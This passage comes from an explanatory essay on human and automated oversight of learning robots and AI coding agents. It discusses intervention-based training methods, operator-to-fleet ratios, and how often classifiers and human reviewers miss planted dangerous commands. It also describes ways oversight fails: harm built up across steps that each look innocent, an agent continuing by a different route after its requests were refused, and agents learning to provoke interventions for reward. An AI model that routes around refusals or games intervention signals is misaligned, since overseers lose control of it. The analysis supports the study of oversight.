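An overseer who blocks single actions can prevent a catastrophe only if changing the last action is enough to avoid it. Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose catastrophes of this kind. In Pong, moving the paddle up at the last moment keeps it out of the forbidden zone, and an overseer needs no skill at the game to see that. Preventing the loss of a point is harder because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier, and the overseer would have to play well enough to recognise it when it happened.

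Driving involves both kinds of danger. A safety driver can brake for a pedestrian who is still far enough away. But the driver can't do much once the car has entered an icy bend too fast, and would have needed to intervene before the bend, when nothing looked wrong.

Harm from software can also build up over several steps. Suppose an agent asks to read a configuration file that contains a password, and an hour later asks to send a log file to an outside service. Each request looks reasonable, but the log now contains the password. Refusing one request may not help if the agent can reach the same result another way. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, then watched the agent continue with a different approach and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit they had tried to set.

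### Requests that nobody can judge

Even an attentive reviewer may not know what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had allowed every action to run automatically. In 31, the request didn't give them enough information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

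Reviewing an agent's finished code is difficult too. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers had trouble reviewing large or multi-file changes, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. More than two-thirds agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

Better information may help. Developers who inspected "diffs", which list what has changed in each file, were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action without close review. This is a correlation, and careful people may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review actions closely.

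If a reviewer approves a harmful command because it looks routine, a Blocker trained on that decision learns to allow similar commands. Collecting more decisions from a confused reviewer doesn't solve this problem.

### What people still catch

Human intervention can work very well when the dangers are visible and the person has time to act. In EGPO's small driving trial, a human guardian kept collisions low, at a fraction of the training cost of a learner without a guardian. In HIL-SERL's robot tests, policies trained with an operator's help succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 54% for policies that only imitated 20 demonstrations per task.

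People are especially useful for noticing when an agent is doing the wrong task. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they asked for. Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. An automated check can detect many dangerous commands, but it may miss work that doesn't match what the user wanted.

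Users also seem to think harder about larger decisions. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so the user can make one decision instead of dozens. Some of those rejections probably concern taste or efficiency, but reviewing a plan also lets a user stop a harmful series of actions before it starts.

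A person is less useful as a second check on individual commands. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and missed 116, of which the testers refused only six.

Anthropic still advises people to personally review the agent's high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on. Claude Code also goes back to asking for permission if its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. In OpenAI's sample of 10,000 actions, the automated reviewer left three for the user to decide, instead of 720. A person can consider three actions properly, provided that the reviewer refers the right ones.

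## How far can the human share of the work be reduced?

The formula for human labour from the Atari experiments measures the hours a person spends labelling before a Blocker can take over. Developers can reduce those hours, get more learning out of each intervention, have one person supervise many robots, or let software intervene instead. Most studies that report a reduction in human work count how often the person acted, which can fall a long way even when the person still has to watch the whole time.

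### Fewer labels with a model that looks ahead

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, had a person block dangerous moves for only the first 1,000 steps in two small grid worlds. A Blocker trained on those steps then took over. The agent also learned a model of the world and used it to plan, which gave it a better start. In the harder world it fell into the water 22 times during training, compared with 157 for a learner with a Blocker but no world model. In the simpler world it reached a dangerous square 7 times, compared with 54. Accidents still happened in the harder world even though its Blocker had caught every dangerous move in a held-out test.

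Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, used a learned model to deal with harm that begins many steps earlier. A person labelled only contact with an obstacle as dangerous. Before each action, software simulates the current policy for $C$ steps in several learned models, and several Blockers score every simulated step:

$$p=\max_{1\le c\le C}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{i,j}\;B_i\bigl(s^{j}_{c-1},a^{j}_{c-1},s^{j}_{c}\bigr)$$

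Here $s^j_c$ is the state that model $j$ predicts after $c$ steps, $a^j_{c-1}$ is the action leading to it, and $B_i$ is the danger that Blocker $i$ estimates. If $p$ passes a threshold, a planner replaces the action.

In one test, a puck had to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. It moved at up to 0.025 units per step and could change its speed by only 0.002 per step, so it needed up to 13 steps to stop. A Blocker that checked only the current action detected the danger too late. The same Blocker worked for a second puck that could stop in one step. With the look-ahead, both pucks had almost no catastrophes.

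The labelling took about three hours for the pucks and a simple robot arm, and about five for a four-legged robot, all in simulation. At 0.1 seconds per label, three hours is about 108,000 labels. To keep dangerous examples frequent, Xu and colleagues hid the penalty for catastrophes from the agent during labelling, so that it didn't learn to avoid the obstacle, and sometimes started it close to the obstacle.

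With a real staircase, someone would have to put the robot near the edge and catch every mistake. Nobody can start an agent next to a danger they haven't thought of. The look-ahead must cover the whole stopping distance, so the designer has to know roughly how long that is.

### How good are people's corrections?

How much a robot can learn from each intervention depends partly on how good the interventions are. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks, for about 200,000 steps in all. They compared each human action with the robot's proposal, using a reference value function learned separately for each task. The human action scored higher in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, so by this measure at least three in ten corrections were no improvement.

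Whole interventions had mixed results too. In 30.1% of them, the robot ended up further from its goal than when the person took over. The corrections were also less efficient than demonstrations in which people controlled the robot from the start.

People tended to intervene after progress had stalled for a while. The robot's latest action was about as good when they intervened as when they didn't. However, under the protocol, participants intervened when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress, which may explain part of this pattern. A rule based on stalled progress predicted 61% of the human interventions in held-out data, but only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted actually happened.

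The reference function measures distance to the goal. An operator who backs the delivery robot away from the stairs moves it further from its destination, so the function would count a good rescue as a bad correction. It can also undervalue an equally good alternative, such as grasping an object from the other side. The study therefore shows that corrections are unreliable examples of efficient work, but it doesn't show how often people fail to prevent harm.

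### Getting more from each intervention

HG-DAgger imitates whatever the person does, which is risky if corrections are often poor. *ROVE* (2026) reports this problem with humanoid robots, where taking over is awkward because the operator first has to match the robot's pose. Policies that imitated the interventions did worse than the initial policy and copied the operators' hesitation. *ROVE*'s method estimates which parts of an intervention led to progress and favours those. Over three rounds, its success rate rose from 45% to 80% at wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster.

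RLIF, a method from 2023, learns from when a person intervenes, regardless of how good the correction is. The agent receives a penalty when the person takes over, and ordinary reinforcement learning passes that penalty back to earlier actions at a discount. With a penalty of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, an action five steps before the takeover gets a penalty of $0.9^5\approx0.59$, so a mistake is still penalised substantially if the person takes over a second late. But if people mostly step in when the robot is stuck, the agent mostly learns to avoid getting stuck.

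HACO (2022) and proxy value propagation (2023), both tested in driving simulators, learn from when a person intervenes and what action the person takes. They train the agent to value the person's action above the one it replaced, without a task reward. Proxy value propagation assigns +1 to the human action and −1 to the rejected one, then spreads these values to nearby steps. Both methods assume that the person's action is better, an assumption that the study of eight participants calls into question.

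HIL-SERL, which the last section described as relying heavily on operators, stores their corrections alongside the robot's own experience and learns from task success, so the robot can learn better actions than a poor correction showed it. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it succeeded in all 50 trials on each of six tasks after 6 to 70 minutes of training, with 20 demonstrations and an operator correcting it throughout.

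Teegavarapu and colleagues add a bonus $b$ for human actions to encourage the robot to explore in their direction. Their method trains two critics, with these targets:

$$Q_{\text{task}}:\; r+\gamma Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')\qquad\qquad Q_{\text{bonus}}:\; r+b+\gamma Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

The robot's policy follows the second critic. The bonus appears only at the step where the person acted, because the first critic estimates the return after that step. With a single critic, the bonus would spread back to the states before the intervention, and the robot would learn to get into situations where the person has to intervene. EGPO needed a limit on interventions to prevent the same exploit.

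The method was tested on a two-armed robot against ordinary reinforcement learning combined with imitation of the corrections. On a task that involved putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket, success rose from 0% to 50%, while the share of steps under human control fell from 25.2% to 18.1%. When the robot had to pour coffee beans from a test tube, success rose from 30% to 70% and human control fell from 23.8% to 10.7%. The coffee bean result comes from ten test episodes. Unsafe events were not counted in either test.

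The largest claimed reduction in training time is less convincing. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, report 99% success at plugging in a USB connector after 30 minutes, compared with about five hours for HIL-SERL. They don't report how much the operator intervened, and they leave the experiments that would isolate the cause of the improvement to future work. The success rates for all six methods on the real robot are also identical to those for one of the simulated tasks, which Wang and Wang don't explain.

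### More robots per person

If robots rarely need help, one person can look after several. Fleet-DAgger (Hoque et al., 2022) extends query rules like ThriftyDAgger's to this case. Each robot gets a priority score based on constraint violations, the student's uncertainty and the robot's estimated risk of failing. Operators go to the robots with the highest scores and stay for at least a set time, and all the robots share one policy that learns from every correction. In simulations with 100 robots, the method yielded up to 8.8 times as much reward per human action as other ways of assigning operators. This measure includes harm to a waiting robot only if the harm reduced the reward.

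Suppose 20 robots each need help 4% of the time. Average demand is $20\times0.04=0.8$ of an operator, so one operator seems to be enough. But if the needs are independent, the chance that two or more robots need help at the same moment is

$$1-0.96^{20}-20\times0.04\times0.96^{19}\approx 0.19$$

With 20 robots and one operator, the robots need help that would fill 80% of the operator's time on average. But at least one robot needs help only 56% of the time, so the operator can spend at most 56% of the time helping, and about 30% of the need goes unmet. The shortfall is larger in practice, because robots that are still waiting add to the queue. In a larger pool with the same ratio, 200 robots and ten operators, only about 5% of the need goes unmet.

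These figures resemble those of Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, which disclosed in 2023 that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time, with about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at a time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. At that ratio, the cars can receive help at most about 2.3% of the time on average.

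Waymo's assistants mostly answer questions, such as whether a lane is closed, while the car stays in control. This arrangement suits problems that can wait, but the car has to respond by itself when a child runs into the road. For the delivery robot, a backup policy that brakes and parks would give the operator time to arrive. Without one, the robot might have to wait for help while it is near the stairs.

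Requests for human help are not always independent, and a team staffed for average demand cannot keep up when too many arrive at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but so many sent confirmation requests at the same time that a backlog formed and some cars held up traffic.

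### Software that steps in for the operator

Liu and colleagues replaced the operator's corrections with rules built around one demonstration. If the robot arm strays more than 2 cm from the demonstrated path, their system, AutoSERL, moves it to a nearby point further along the path. If the arm gets stuck near the object, AutoSERL moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. AutoSERL stops intervening once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten interventions.

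AutoSERL also reached 50 successes out of 50 on all six tasks, and it trained at least as fast as HIL-SERL on five of them. It needed a single demonstration instead of 20 demonstrations and constant correction, although someone still had to choose the recovery points and mark each success by hand. The rules depend on each other. When the researchers removed only the recovery rule, the robot did worse than with no help, because the path guidance could lead it into places where it got stuck.

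The rules also can't handle failures that the demonstration doesn't contain. In a test by Lin and colleagues, the gripper closed without picking up a ring. AutoSERL returned the arm to the demonstrated path, and the robot continued without the ring.

UniIntervene, by Deng and colleagues, learns when to step in. It estimates the robot's progress as a value $V$ between 0 and 1, and calculates

$$R_t=(1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma_r^{\,i}\,\bigl(\epsilon-\Delta V_{t-i}\bigr)$$

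where $\epsilon$ is the expected gain per step, $\Delta V$ is the actual gain, and $\gamma_r$ gives recent steps more weight. If the value should rise by 0.02 per step but rises by only 0.01 over five steps, the total shortfall is 0.09, ignoring the weights. When $R_t$ is high, the software finds a similar failure in its records and steers the robot towards the good state that followed it.

Its successor, UniIntervene++, can also use scripted routines. It has the best combination of results among these methods, after 29 to 131 minutes of training per task. The table compares each system with HIL-SERL in the same study.

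| System | Human control before | Human control after | Success before | Success after | Did the study measure safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSERL | Corrections throughout | None reported | 100% | 100% | No |
| UniIntervene | 34.3% of steps | 14.6% | 81% | 88% | No |
| UniIntervene++ | 54.0% of steps | 0.8% | 83.7% | 89.7% | No |

The robot needed about as much help with UniIntervene++ as with HIL-SERL. Software or a person was in control for 56% of training steps, slightly more than the operator's share under HIL-SERL. Some of the human work also moved to an earlier stage, because someone had to write the scripted routines. Lin and colleagues tested the system without these routines on two tasks, and success fell to zero on both.

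The 0.8% also excludes the time the operator spent watching. The longest task took 131 minutes to train, and the operator controlled 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. These takeovers came mainly early on, when the untrained policy could enter unsafe states, but the operator was also the safety override and so had to be ready to react for all 131 minutes. The Uber accident and the coding-agent experiments suggest that people are bad at staying ready when they have so little to do.

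### Software that reviews other software

For coding agents, a second language model can read each proposed action and approve it, reject it or refer it to the user. In OpenAI's sample, such a reviewer left the user only three decisions. This shows how much the reviewer reduced interruptions, but not how many harmful actions it let through.

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands does measure safety. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, so putting a person behind the classifier would have reduced the misses only from 11.0% to 10.4%. If the testers and the classifier made mistakes independently, the testers' overall refusal rate predicts about 16 refusals. The numbers are small, but they suggest that commands that look harmless to the classifier tend to look harmless to people as well.

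### Which errors pass from the person to the software?

An automated overseer doesn't get tired, but it can repeat mistakes in the decisions it learned from. A Blocker copies wrong labels, and a gate trained on the moments when people took over may learn to step in as late as they did. Xu and colleagues' method avoids learning this delay because the person labels dangerous states and the software works out when to act, but it can't protect the robot from an obstacle that nobody labelled.

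Software can also be designed to catch only some of the problems a human overseer would. Deng and colleagues designed UniIntervene for runs that are safe but unproductive, which they regard as the main reason operators step in. To train its estimate of progress, they label the steps of a successful run with values that rise steadily from 0 to 1, and every step of a failed run with 0. If the delivery robot takes the short route along the edge of the stairs and arrives safely, every step along the edge counts as progress. The next time it takes that route, the estimate rises as expected and nothing triggers an intervention. They acknowledge that rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures still need human supervision.

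Training on task success can remove some of the faults a robot inherits from a demonstration. In one of AutoSERL's tests, the demonstration took 99 steps and the trained robot needed 54, so it didn't keep the person's detours. The robot could improve on the demonstration because a faster success earned more reward. But if the person overlooked a danger and the reward doesn't measure it, further training doesn't teach the robot or its automated overseer to avoid it.
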